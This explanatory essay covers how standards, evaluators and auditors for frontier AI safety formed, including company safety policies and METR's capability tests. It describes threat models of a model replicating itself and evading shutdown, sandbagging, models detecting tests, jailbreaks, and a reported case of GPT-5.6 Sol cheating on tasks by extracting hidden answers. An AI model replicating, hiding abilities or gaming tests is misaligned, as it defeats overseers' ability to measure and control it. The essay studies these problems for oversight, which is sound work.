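# Standard-setters, evaluation designers and auditors for frontier AI safety: how the industry formed and what drives it

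## The argument that a voluntary standard would create an industry

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They make safety claims, for instance that a model gives no useful help to someone building a biological weapon, or that thieves could not easily copy it. A small industry of non-profits, commercial firms and government institutes now writes standards for such claims, tests the models and audits the companies. In 2023, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, explained why he expected such an industry to form and what he hoped it would lead to.

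Auditing is needed because outsiders cannot see most of the evidence. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that published material rarely gives the precise conditions of a test, and that readers cannot tell whether a company softened or withheld a bad result. Some of this secrecy is justified, since details about weapons risks or security could help an attacker. Some models are never released because the developer uses them only in-house. Outsiders who do gain access usually work under a privately negotiated contract, and the developer can influence the timing, the scope and what is published.

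Even with access to a model, an evaluator may misjudge what it can do, because that depends on the instructions, tools and extra training it is given. A poor test result may reflect a weak model or an unskilled tester. Karnofsky made this point in an interview, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), and added that companies know their models far better than an outsider can and keep many versions of them. His example was ARC Evals (since renamed METR), which tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 could make copies of itself. The group concluded that, as far as it could tell, the model could not, but it had not yet tried giving the model extra training for the task.

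Developers have knowledge that outsiders lack, but they lose money when a safety finding delays a release. At a workshop reported in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, head of Humane Intelligence, described the usual practice: "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

### From a rough standard to government rules

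In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction*, Karnofsky (2023) recommended standards as one of four measures to reduce the risk from misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend. He disclosed that his wife was president of Anthropic and owned equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. His argument for standards begins with someone publishing a "very hacky and imperfect" voluntary standard on dangerous capabilities, which several leading companies declare that they will follow.

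His example concerns a model that seems able to replicate autonomously. Given access to its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), such a model could plausibly multiply into thousands of copies, gather tens of millions of dollars for them to spend, and survive if a few private companies tried to shut it down. It might do this without hacking, by earning money through online piecework or scams, renting server space and installing itself there. Under the example standard, a company with such a model may not deploy it, or move on to significantly larger ones, without strong assurances of security and alignment. Reputable outsiders test security by trying to break into the company's systems. To show alignment, the company publishes its reasons for believing that the model does what its makers intend, addresses the main grounds for doubt and takes public comments, perhaps with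 an external review as well.

Even this sketch includes work for outsiders. People have to design the replication test, attempt the break-in and decide what "seems able" means. For that last task, Karnofsky allows for an auditor, an internal test that an auditor probes, or just an internal test whose designers know that a colleague might expose them.

Companies might sign up out of conviction, under pressure from staff and the press, or because they expect regulation and want it to resemble what they already do. Once several have signed, a company that has not starts to stand out. Karnofsky expects it to have a worse reputation and more trouble attracting staff and customers, partly because campaigners will try to make that happen.

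He then says, in a single sentence, that self-regulation by a handful of companies creates an ecosystem of standard-setters, evaluation designers and auditors. He does not say who would pay them. When Wiblin asked whether there was room for a big business in vetting models, Karnofsky instead discussed the effect on developers. Large drug companies are good at running trials and documenting safety because the US drug regulator keeps unproven products off the market, and he hoped that good tests would give AI companies a similar commercial reason to make their systems safe and prove it. That would give developers a reason to hire their own safety staff, but independent firms would benefit only if someone required outside proof, which a voluntary standard does little to guarantee.

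When a government later decides to regulate, Karnofsky expects it to hire people from this ecosystem and copy its frameworks, since his impression is that governments prefer to take over what already works. The rules would then become harder to evade, perhaps because government-authorised auditors would have wide discretion to declare a system unsafe. The United States might then impose the rules abroad, by means ranging from threats of sanctions to cyberwarfare. Karnofsky restated the domestic part of the plan in 2024 in *Good job opportunities for helping with the most important century*, which described tests that trigger required safeguards and added that enforcement by the companies themselves would not be good enough in the long run.

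The essay's claim about governments is an impression, with no cases to support it. Karnofsky returned to the claim after he had joined Anthropic and led the rewriting of its safety policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) judges that requirements to have such a policy make up a substantial part of the most promising regulation that has passed or come close to passing. He sees nothing close to a law that requires specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause. He observes that policymakers find it much easier to require what developers already do. This supports the prediction that governments will copy existing practice, but it counts against the prediction that the rules will become stricter, because copied rules would be as loose as the practice they came from.

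### The comparison with cage-free eggs

Karnofsky points to farm animal welfare as an example of how pledges might spread. In early 2015 the catering companies Aramark and Sodexo promised to stop buying eggs from caged hens. McDonald's made the same promise for North America that September, and Taco Bell, Wendy's and other chains followed within months. Open Philanthropy's *Why Are the US Corporate Cage-Free Campaigns Succeeding?* calls the McDonald's pledge "a critical domino" and counts more than 200 American companies that eventually signed. Campaigners targeted one sector at a time, so that each company saw its direct competitors make the pledge.

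A model from sociology shows why the early signatures matter. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) defines an actor's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that actor does, which is the point where the advantages of joining begin to outweigh the disadvantages. Suppose five developers, A to E, are deciding whether to sign. A will sign regardless, B once one other company has signed, C once two have, D once three have and E once four have. A's signature leads B to sign, their two signatures lead C to sign, and so on until all five have signed. If B instead waits for two others, A signs and nobody follows, even though A, C, D and E are as willing as before.

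The process can also run backwards. Suppose all five companies have signed, with the original thresholds, and A withdraws. E now sees only three other signatories and leaves. D then sees only two and leaves, followed by C and B for the same reason. Karnofsky's starting standard does little to prevent this, since a company that abandons it only has to disclose that it has done so. Real companies would probably leave more slowly than the model implies, because breaking a public promise tends to be worse for a company than never having made one.

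The egg campaigns had help that a new AI standard might lack. Activists had spent years filming inside farms, and they backed their requests with protests, advertising and shareholder resolutions. California also required, from January 2015, that all eggs sold in the state come from hens with more space. Open Philanthropy, the source of this account, put $3 million into the American campaigns, so it is describing work it paid for. It concedes, though, that much of the success may have been inevitable after the early pledges.

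Companies did not keep every pledge. The American pledges were to affect about 70% of the country's non-organic flock. Open Philanthropy's *A Case Study on Corporate Campaigns for Farm Animal Welfare* (2025) puts the cage-free share of American hens at 46%, up from 10%. That is a large increase but still well short of what was pledged, even allowing for the slightly different base. *Will companies meet their animal welfare commitments?* lists companies that let their deadlines pass without reporting progress and describes others whose careful wording left them a way out.

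Farm animal standards can refer to cages, which are easy to recognise. Karnofsky told Wiblin in July 2023 that AI was not ready for a standard that prescriptive, because nobody could say exactly how much more powerful a model had to be before it needed a new test. He suggested that companies might begin by proposing their own tests and limits, and the first company safety policies took this approach.

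### The roles and their conflicting interests

A standard-setter specifies what a developer must do or show, or how others should carry out a test or an audit. One example is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formed by nine countries and the European Union. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which the network published, advises outside evaluators on method. An evaluation designer devises the tests, as ARC Evals did when it worked out how to test whether a model could make money, open an account with a server company and copy itself there.

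An auditor checks a developer's claims and practices against a standard, using information the public does not have. It might read access records and interview security staff to find out whether a company guards its model weights as it promised in its policy.

An example shows how an evaluation differs from an audit. Suppose an evaluation finds that a model completes six of ten replication tasks. On its own, that score is neither a pass nor a fail. An auditor would ask whether the company tested its strongest version of the model, whether its policy calls for extra safeguards at that score, and whether those safeguards exist and work. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" more broadly, to include studies of the organisation behind a model, but they also hold that tests of a model alone cannot establish whether a company is managing its risks.

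An accreditor decides whether auditors or evaluators are competent and independent. The European Union's AI Office took a step towards this role with the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), which sought expert advice on how qualified and independent external evaluators should be. The payer funds the examination and may be the developer being examined. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, by the audit firm BABL AI, explains that under ISAE 3000, the general international standard for assurance work, commissioning an examination is a separate role that a regulator, a third party or the examined organisation can fill. The last role is the user of the findings, such as an insurer setting a premium or a hospital choosing a system.

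A developer wants a favourable finding that customers will believe, without delays to a release or leaks of its secrets. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers, describes outside assessments as a way to confirm safety claims, add independence and supplement expertise "in appropriate contexts". Users would rather decide for themselves which contexts are appropriate, and they want enough detail to compare companies.

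Auditors want access, a reputation for rigour and further contracts. When the developer pays, a severe report may help the auditor's reputation but lose it the client, an effect researchers have measured in older audit industries. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and work on standard terms, so that developers cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund. Such a fund would make each auditor less dependent on the developer it examines, though the industry would still be paying for its own examination.

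Evaluation designers receive two sound pieces of advice about publishing their tests, but cannot fully follow both with the same test. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends maximum transparency as the default, with enough detail for others to replicate a test where feasible. The International Network, to which Canada belongs, warns that models trained on a test's contents may get inflated scores, and suggests keeping questions or answers private.

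Standard-setters want strict rules and many signatories, but each strict clause raises some company's threshold for signing, in the sense used in the five-company example. Accreditors have a similar problem with auditors, since strict requirements leave few firms qualified to do the work.

### Gaming and overtaking

Karnofsky accepts that companies could game any plausible standard. They could choose a lenient auditor, or follow the wording of a ban on larger models while defeating its purpose. He argues that loose rules still affect behaviour, because a company that releases a model it cannot show to be safe risks bad publicity and discontent among its staff. This effect depends on outsiders noticing the evasion, on the company caring when they do, and on who decides whether a model has crossed a danger line.

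Karnofsky's later experience at Anthropic is relevant to that last point. Under the company's earlier policy, finding that a model had reached certain capabilities would have meant a pause or slowdown. Karnofsky reports "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it had not, although he does not think the company made unreasonable calls. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an outside research centre, lists the same incentive among Anthropic's reasons for changing the policy. A company's own findings therefore become less trustworthy as their consequences become more serious. An outside examiner would help, but the pressure would then fall on the examiner.

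A model might also conceal its abilities during a test, which researchers call sandbagging. When Wiblin raised this, Karnofsky guessed that models would become visibly dangerous before they could sandbag reliably, and that this order would leave time to respond. He also thought that testers could compare successively larger models and look for a sudden change in the trend of their scores.

Karnofsky was more troubled by the possibility that standards would slow down careful companies while others overtook them, which he named when Wiblin asked for the best objection. One of his replies is that reckless companies may struggle to attract staff and customers, which assumes that engineers and buyers can tell which companies are reckless and care about it. Another is to let a company go ahead once a rival has built a comparable system or is close to it. Wiblin answered that the most reckless company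 would then lead all the others, and Karnofsky conceded that letting companies go ahead when a rival is only close might speed things up a little. He added that if the leaders had to drop the standard after a few years, they would still have had better incentives during those years.

In a comment that Karnofsky reproduces in a footnote and calls reasonable, the researcher Carl Shulman estimates how quickly companies that reject a standard could become as dangerous as today's leaders. He says effective computing power, which combines hardware and better algorithms, was growing at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a company with a quarter of the leaders' resources could pose the danger they pose today within one year, and a company with one sixteenth could do so within two. The harm done by egg producers that keep their cages does not grow in this way. A standard with holdouts therefore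 delays the danger, and the value of the delay depends on what people manage to do in that time, such as finding better ways to align the models.

Karnofsky's remaining hope is that regulation will bind the holdouts before they catch up, but in the same interview he advised against counting on legislation to be well designed, fast or soon. By 2026 he was writing that he had never expected responsible companies to slow down alone while others would not. With that position, he avoids the objection that less careful companies would overtake those that stopped, but he also gives up the halt that made the 2023 example a safeguard.

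Much therefore depends on how a particular check works in practice. Five questions bring this out, whether the examiner is a non-profit, a commercial firm or a government institute:

1. Who writes the standard? A developer that writes its own can set a bar it already clears.
2. Who pays, and can the payer replace an examiner whose findings it dislikes?
3. What may the examiner see? The answer can range from the public product to unreleased models, internal records and interviews with staff.
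4. What may the examiner publish, and does the developer have a say over the text or the timing?
5. What follows a bad finding? A company may face nothing at all, some embarrassment, a delayed release or a legal penalty.

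## Company safety policies as the first standard

The closest real counterpart to Karnofsky's rough voluntary standard is the frontier safety policy, a document in which a developer sets out which capabilities would require which safeguards. Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he worked with METR in 2023 to develop and pitch the idea. He hoped that such policies would push companies to prepare safeguards in time, give regulators practices that had already been tried, and build agreement about when a model becomes dangerous.

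### How the policies spread

Anthropic published the first of these policies, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. That autumn, ahead of the AI Safety Summit it was hosting, the British government asked seven companies to outline their safety policies. *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies* lists OpenAI, DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft among them. OpenAI later published its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic (2026) says that both followed within a few months and were effects of its own policy.

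At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the major US developers promised world leaders that they would maintain and follow safety frameworks. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, these were to contain tiered risk thresholds that trigger specific safeguards. By early 2026, GovAI counted 11 companies besides Anthropic that had adopted similar frameworks.

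The sequence resembles the cascade in the five-company example. But governments asked for policies twice within the first year, so a company may have published one to satisfy a government rather than to keep up with a rival. We can't tell from this history how many companies would have followed the early adopters without those requests. Companies that promised a government a policy also did not always publish one quickly. Gallagher reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders. It published a fuller version in August, six months after its own deadline.

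### How one rule works

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a frontier safety policy typically has two stages of assessment. The developer first tests whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. If it has, the developer adds safeguards, tests them, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) includes a threshold for known types of chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it to catastrophic effect. Anthropic then applies protections it calls ASL-3. Programs called classifiers screen the model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous content, and only trusted users get exemptions. Testers and bounty hunters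 look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the safeguards, and security controls protect the model's weights.

It is difficult to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic's models pass most of the biology tests that the company can run quickly, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that a novice could build a weapon. Anthropic supported a large trial involving real laboratory work, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the end. In May 2025 the company activated the safeguards as a precaution because it could not rule out that the threshold had been crossed. Its own staff decided what evidence would be enough to rule that out. More than nine months later, Karnofsky wrote that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was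 high.

A model crosses a further threshold, for novel weapons, if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists in the world with the necessary expertise. For such models, Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, and to advise policymakers on the most worrying routes to such a weapon. It recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry, under which developers should be able to argue that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably or to cause catastrophe with stolen weights. Anthropic expects this to require roughly "SL4", a security level defined by the research organisation RAND and meant to protect against state-level thieves. It does not promise to reach that level unilaterally, so an auditor could find that Anthropic had followed its plan but fallen well short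 of what it considers safe.

### What the policies ask of outsiders

Some clauses create work for other organisations. GovAI notes that a third party reviews each year whether Anthropic has kept its main procedural commitments. The company's bug bounty programme, which pays people who find ways around the safeguards, has hundreds of participants. Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months and has provided for outside experts to read it with few or no redactions and publish a review of the company's reasoning. METR has taken on some of these reviews.

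According to GovAI, version 3.0 made such a review compulsory only if Anthropic had a "highly capable" model and had significantly redacted the report. In version 3.4, a model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the automation of research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. The second test is demanding because growth compounds. If models normally improve by the equivalent of a ninefold increase in scale each year, doubling the pace means fitting two years of growth into one, an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

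In February 2026 Anthropic said that none of its models yet required outside review, though it was running pilots. Two months later it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects part of the company's board, the power to request a review and approve the reviewer (Anthropic, 2026). The trustees can now order a review even if the company does not want one, which the earlier version of the policy did not allow.

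Anthropic makes most other decisions itself. It sets the thresholds, decides whether a model has crossed them, chooses its safety goals and grades its own progress. It also checks itself for lapses. In October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline and that some of its tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval to six months so that staff would not rush the work. In May 2025, the month in which it activated the ASL-3 safeguards, it also narrowed the security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic did not need approval from an independent standard-setter for either change, though one might have agreed to both.

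The Frontier Model Forum gives outside assessors three possible functions:

- **Confirmation:** the assessor checks the developer's own work, for example by repeating a test on which a model scored just below a threshold, or by asking whether a quiz about pathogens measures the ability to build a weapon.
- **Robustness:** the assessor tests the same safety claim with methods of its own choosing, which may include attempts to break the safeguards.
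- **Supplementation:** the assessor contributes expertise or staff that the developer lacks, for instance in a highly specialised field.

The developer decides which of these it wants, and it engages assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". The Forum suggests that confirmation alone may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold. But the developer's own tests determine how far away the model appears to be, so a company that underestimates its model's capabilities would order the lightest check when it needed a thorough one.

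Confirmation also has technical limits, according to the Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI developers. To repeat a test, an assessor may need a nearly identical version of the model and the exact prompts and scoring rules, which are often hard to supply. An assessor who reviews documents learns how the safeguards should work, which may differ from how they perform under attack. The Forum adds that few organisations can do rigorous assessments and that the lack of technical standards makes their results hard to compare. It wrote this in August 2025, two years after Karnofsky's essay and about a year before Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to admit embedded evaluators.

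### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Before 2026, Anthropic presented its policy as a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels" (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2025). GovAI shows that even the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions, but only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer coming close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version extended this exception to cover any competitor that was passing a threshold, or about to pass one, without equivalent safeguards.

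Version 3.0, released in February 2026, removed the pledge. It separated the company's own plan from its recommendations for the industry, and introduced the risk reports and a "roadmap" of public, non-binding safety goals. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and committed to making a significant effort to match any competitor whose safeguards proved more effective, provided the cost was similar. An April amendment clarified that the company could still pause if it chose to.

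Anthropic gives three reasons for the change. First, the thresholds turned out to be so ambiguous that approaching one did not persuade other companies or governments to act. Second, US politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Third, a single company might be unable to put the later safeguards in place. Anthropic's example is SL5, the security level meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable attackers, which RAND judges "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have defined its later safety levels loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

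Karnofsky, who has a large financial stake in Anthropic through his wife, thinks the old policy worked well inside the company when the target was ambitious but within reach. He credits it with Anthropic's strong defences against jailbreaks on weapons questions, which needed help from many teams with other priorities. In his view, its effect on security was mixed, since the focus on model weights may have drawn effort away from duller, more general improvements.

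He saw no way to meet the requirements for the next safety levels in time without a pause, perhaps for years, or restrictions that would amount to one. Staff could either bet on projects that were unlikely to succeed or improve security gradually and hope that the requirements would not apply soon. He also doubts that a pause would have caused useful alarm. Anthropic could not have shown that its models were safe or convinced others that they were dangerous, and people might have concluded that it was raising a false alarm.

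Anthropic and Karnofsky disagree about why developers don't slow down, which matters for the cascade. In its policy, Anthropic attributes the rewrite to a "collective action problem", in which one company's caution achieves little unless the others join in. Karnofsky denies that the race is a coordination problem. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025, he argues that too many developers do not want to slow down at all, and that they would welcome Anthropic's withdrawal because it would improve their chances of winning. If he is right, some developers would never agree to pause, however many rivals signed first, unlike the companies in the five-company example. They may still be willing to publish a policy, which is a much smaller sacrifice.

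### The critics' case

Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted the retreat in July 2024. Gallagher quotes their claim that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They argued that training a frontier model costs billions, and that the investors and computing suppliers who make it possible will not tolerate commitments that reduce their returns. In their view, even a company founded for safety must then act like a profit maximiser to keep its access to money and hardware.

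The rewrite supports much of this prediction. Anthropic dropped its most demanding commitment before it had ever forced the company to stop. But it kept the ASL-3 safeguards, which take up staff time and sometimes annoy customers by blocking harmless requests. Anthropic's record therefore better fits the narrower claim that a company may keep safeguards it can maintain while competing, but will probably abandon any that would stop it from competing.

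Other critics object to how Anthropic presented the pledge. In the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalls hearing from Anthropic employees, more than a dozen times, that the policy bound the company. Another objection in that discussion is that a company has not committed itself to anything if it can rewrite the commitment at will. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic gave too strong an impression that it had made a binding promise, but he says that he always expected a new kind of policy to change fundamentally and that he has seen few specific examples of who promised what to whom.

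GovAI's analysts viewed the rewrite negatively at first, then more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep. They still see a loss, because a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and a report that admits high risk but defends the release will attract less attention. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the risk reports.

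The early case for these policies rested partly on the prospect of regulation. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* concedes that voluntary commitments are unlikely to have adequate oversight or to reach every developer. Its author supported the policies because they made effective regulation more likely, and would have had serious reservations otherwise. By that standard, the rewrite matters less than what legislators do with the policies.

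Gallagher also gives examples of companies that left clauses in their policies but interpreted them in their own favour. She writes for the Midas Project, a group that looks for violations of such policies, so she chose these examples as a critic.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that the Preparedness Framework required safeguards against misalignment for a model with that rating. OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the requirement, but called the wording ambiguous. It interpreted the framework as requiring the safeguards only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods, and said it had no robust way to measure that ability.

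Google had promised new evaluations whenever an update brought a "material increase in performance". It then released an upgraded "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked whether Google had done new risk evaluations, Google first said that the ones for Gemini 3 Pro applied, and later said it had done additional ones.

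xAI had a rule with a number in it: it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week after publishing the rule, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and explained that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. The number made the conflict easy for outsiders to see, which vaguer wording would not have done. As with OpenAI and Google, though, the company that wrote the rule also decided what it covered.

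### How the companies compare

The broadest comparison comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. A panel of seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their scores. These are the overall grades and those for the two areas closest to outside scrutiny:

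| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The risk assessment grade comes closest to measuring outside scrutiny. Three of its six indicators cover independent review of safety evaluations, external testing before release, and bug bounties. The other three cover internal tests, so a company can raise its grade without involving outsiders. OpenAI did slightly better than the other companies on risk assessment, partly because it works with a range of external testers. In its comments on safety frameworks, the panel credits Anthropic with commitments to third-party audits. The institute advises Google DeepMind to establish an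 independent audit, Meta to set up auditing mechanisms, and OpenAI to stop letting company leaders override its internal Safety Advisory Group.

The panel members who graded the companies chose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how far they disagreed. Much of the evidence comes from the companies, which also earn credit for answering the institute's survey. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D- for safety frameworks although neither company has published one, and the institute says their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation. The index separates the top three companies from the bottom three more reliably than it ranks Anthropic against OpenAI.

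Despite these limits, the index shows which developers the cascade did not reach. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no published framework, and the institute urges Mistral, the leading European developer, to publish a full one. The index also finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. This looks like the five-company cascade in reverse, with companies copying one another's retreat, although commercial pressure could have led each of the four to retreat independently.

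There was a partial cascade, which governments pushed along, but it mainly spread a type of document. A few clauses, such as xAI's 50% limit, work as a safety standard because outsiders can check a company's conduct against them. The policies as a group don't work as a standard, because each company sets its own safeguards and its own thresholds, often without numbers. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have still built on the common form. The lack of common content makes work harder for evaluators and auditors, because after learning to check one company against its policy they have to start again with different thresholds at the next.

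## METR, from test designer to outside reviewer

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, is the best-known independent evaluator of frontier models. It helped design the first frontier safety policies and now examines companies that have adopted them. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, founded METR in 2022. According to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*, it began as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center. The team became known in March 2023 for testing whether GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude could replicate autonomously. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its posts, shows that the team announced plans to leave the Alignment Research Center in September 2023 and published its case for responsible scaling policies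 a week later. It took the name METR that December.

At first METR was careful not to present itself as an auditor. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as pilots, with no formal arrangements or commitments on access. It wanted such arrangements, and it offered to help governments and other auditors run tests it had designed, which is close to the route Karnofsky had predicted.

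METR's *Featured Research* lists 15 model evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026. Developers cooperated in 12 of them. The other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and the Qwen series, whose weights anyone can download. METR needs the developer's consent to test an unreleased model.

### Designing a capability test

An evaluation designer starts with a harm, identifies the steps a model would take to cause it, and turns each step into one or more tasks. For autonomous replication, the harm that ARC Evals first studied, the steps include earning money and renting a server. Each task has a fixed starting point, a set of tools and a rule for deciding whether the model has succeeded.

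Testing tasks separately is cheaper and safer than running a full rehearsal, but the scores are hard to combine. If a plan has ten steps and a model completes each one 90% of the time, with one try per step, it will complete all ten only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). A model that can detect and fix its mistakes would do better, so high scores on the separate tasks are consistent with a wide range of success rates on the full plan.

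The tasks take a lot of work to build, because an unclear instruction can make a capable model fail and a loose scoring rule can let a weak one pass. In December 2023 METR offered bounties for task ideas, detailed specifications and well-tested implementations.

Designers then time skilled people on the same tasks. These times put very different tasks on a common scale of difficulty, but they depend on who does the work. An engineer who already knows a program will repair it faster than an equally good one who has never seen it.

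Next, the tester has to get the model's best performance by giving it suitable instructions and tools and enough time. For one evaluation in 2026, OpenAI gave METR two versions of a model, access to its raw written reasoning and a guide to running it with OpenAI's own software.

Testers rarely have as much time as they want. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test a model named Astra but got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators that METR helped to write, warns that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Rushed testers are more likely to underestimate a model's abilities than to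 overestimate them, because it takes time to find good instructions and tools for the model.

After scoring the attempts, the designer should state what the result cannot show. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to draw conclusions beyond the settings testers tried. Models also increasingly detect tests and may behave differently in them. And a capability test measures only whether a model can do something, not whether it would.

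### The 50% time horizon

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains, METR gives the model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day. It then fits a logistic curve to the results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

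Here t is the time a skilled person needs for a task, p(t) is the model's chance of completing it, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance is one half. The slope, β, sets how quickly the chance falls each time the task doubles in length.

METR's older figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, allow a worked example. They put the model's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. Putting the 80% figure into the formula gives the slope:

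β = ln(0.8 / 0.2) / log₂(289 / 27) = 1.386 / 3.42 ≈ 0.405

A 16-hour task takes 960 minutes, which is 1.73 doublings beyond the 50% horizon. The formula therefore gives:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(0.405 × 1.73)) ≈ 0.33

So the model should complete about one in three 16-hour tasks, even though its horizon is under five hours. METR later revised its set of tasks, which raised the two horizons to 5 hours 20 minutes and 42 minutes. The same calculation with these figures gives 32%, which is almost unchanged.

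A model can therefore complete some tasks longer than its horizon and fail some shorter ones. The horizon also doesn't measure how long the model can keep running, since t is the time a person would take. Which point on the curve matters depends on the harm. An attacker who can try a 16-hour task five times, with a one-in-three chance each time, has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. An agent that has to work unattended without a serious mistake needs a much higher success rate on each task.

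METR's *Why donate?* reports that the horizon doubled about every seven months over six years. Some errors that would make a single model's horizon wrong would not change this trend. If METR's human testers took twice as long as they should have on every task, every model's horizon would be double what it should be, but the doubling time would be the same.

### When the model cheats

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different answers. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depended on what METR did with such attempts:

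| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not stated |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which may underestimate a model that could have done the task without cheating. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

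METR published all three results and said that none was a robust measurement. Under its usual rule, it would have published only one number, a horizon close to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. METR also suspects that the way it words its tasks and prompts affects how often models cheat.

Although its own test gave no clear answer, METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, the company it was evaluating.

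METR's tasks are too short for the strongest models, and cheating made this problem worse. Suppose one model has a horizon of 270 hours and another has twice that, 540 hours, and both have the slope calculated above for Claude Opus 4.5. On an eight-hour task, the formula gives the first an 89% chance of success and the second 92%, so METR would need a great many such tasks to tell them apart. Longer tasks would help, but timing a single person on a 270-hour task takes nearly seven working weeks.

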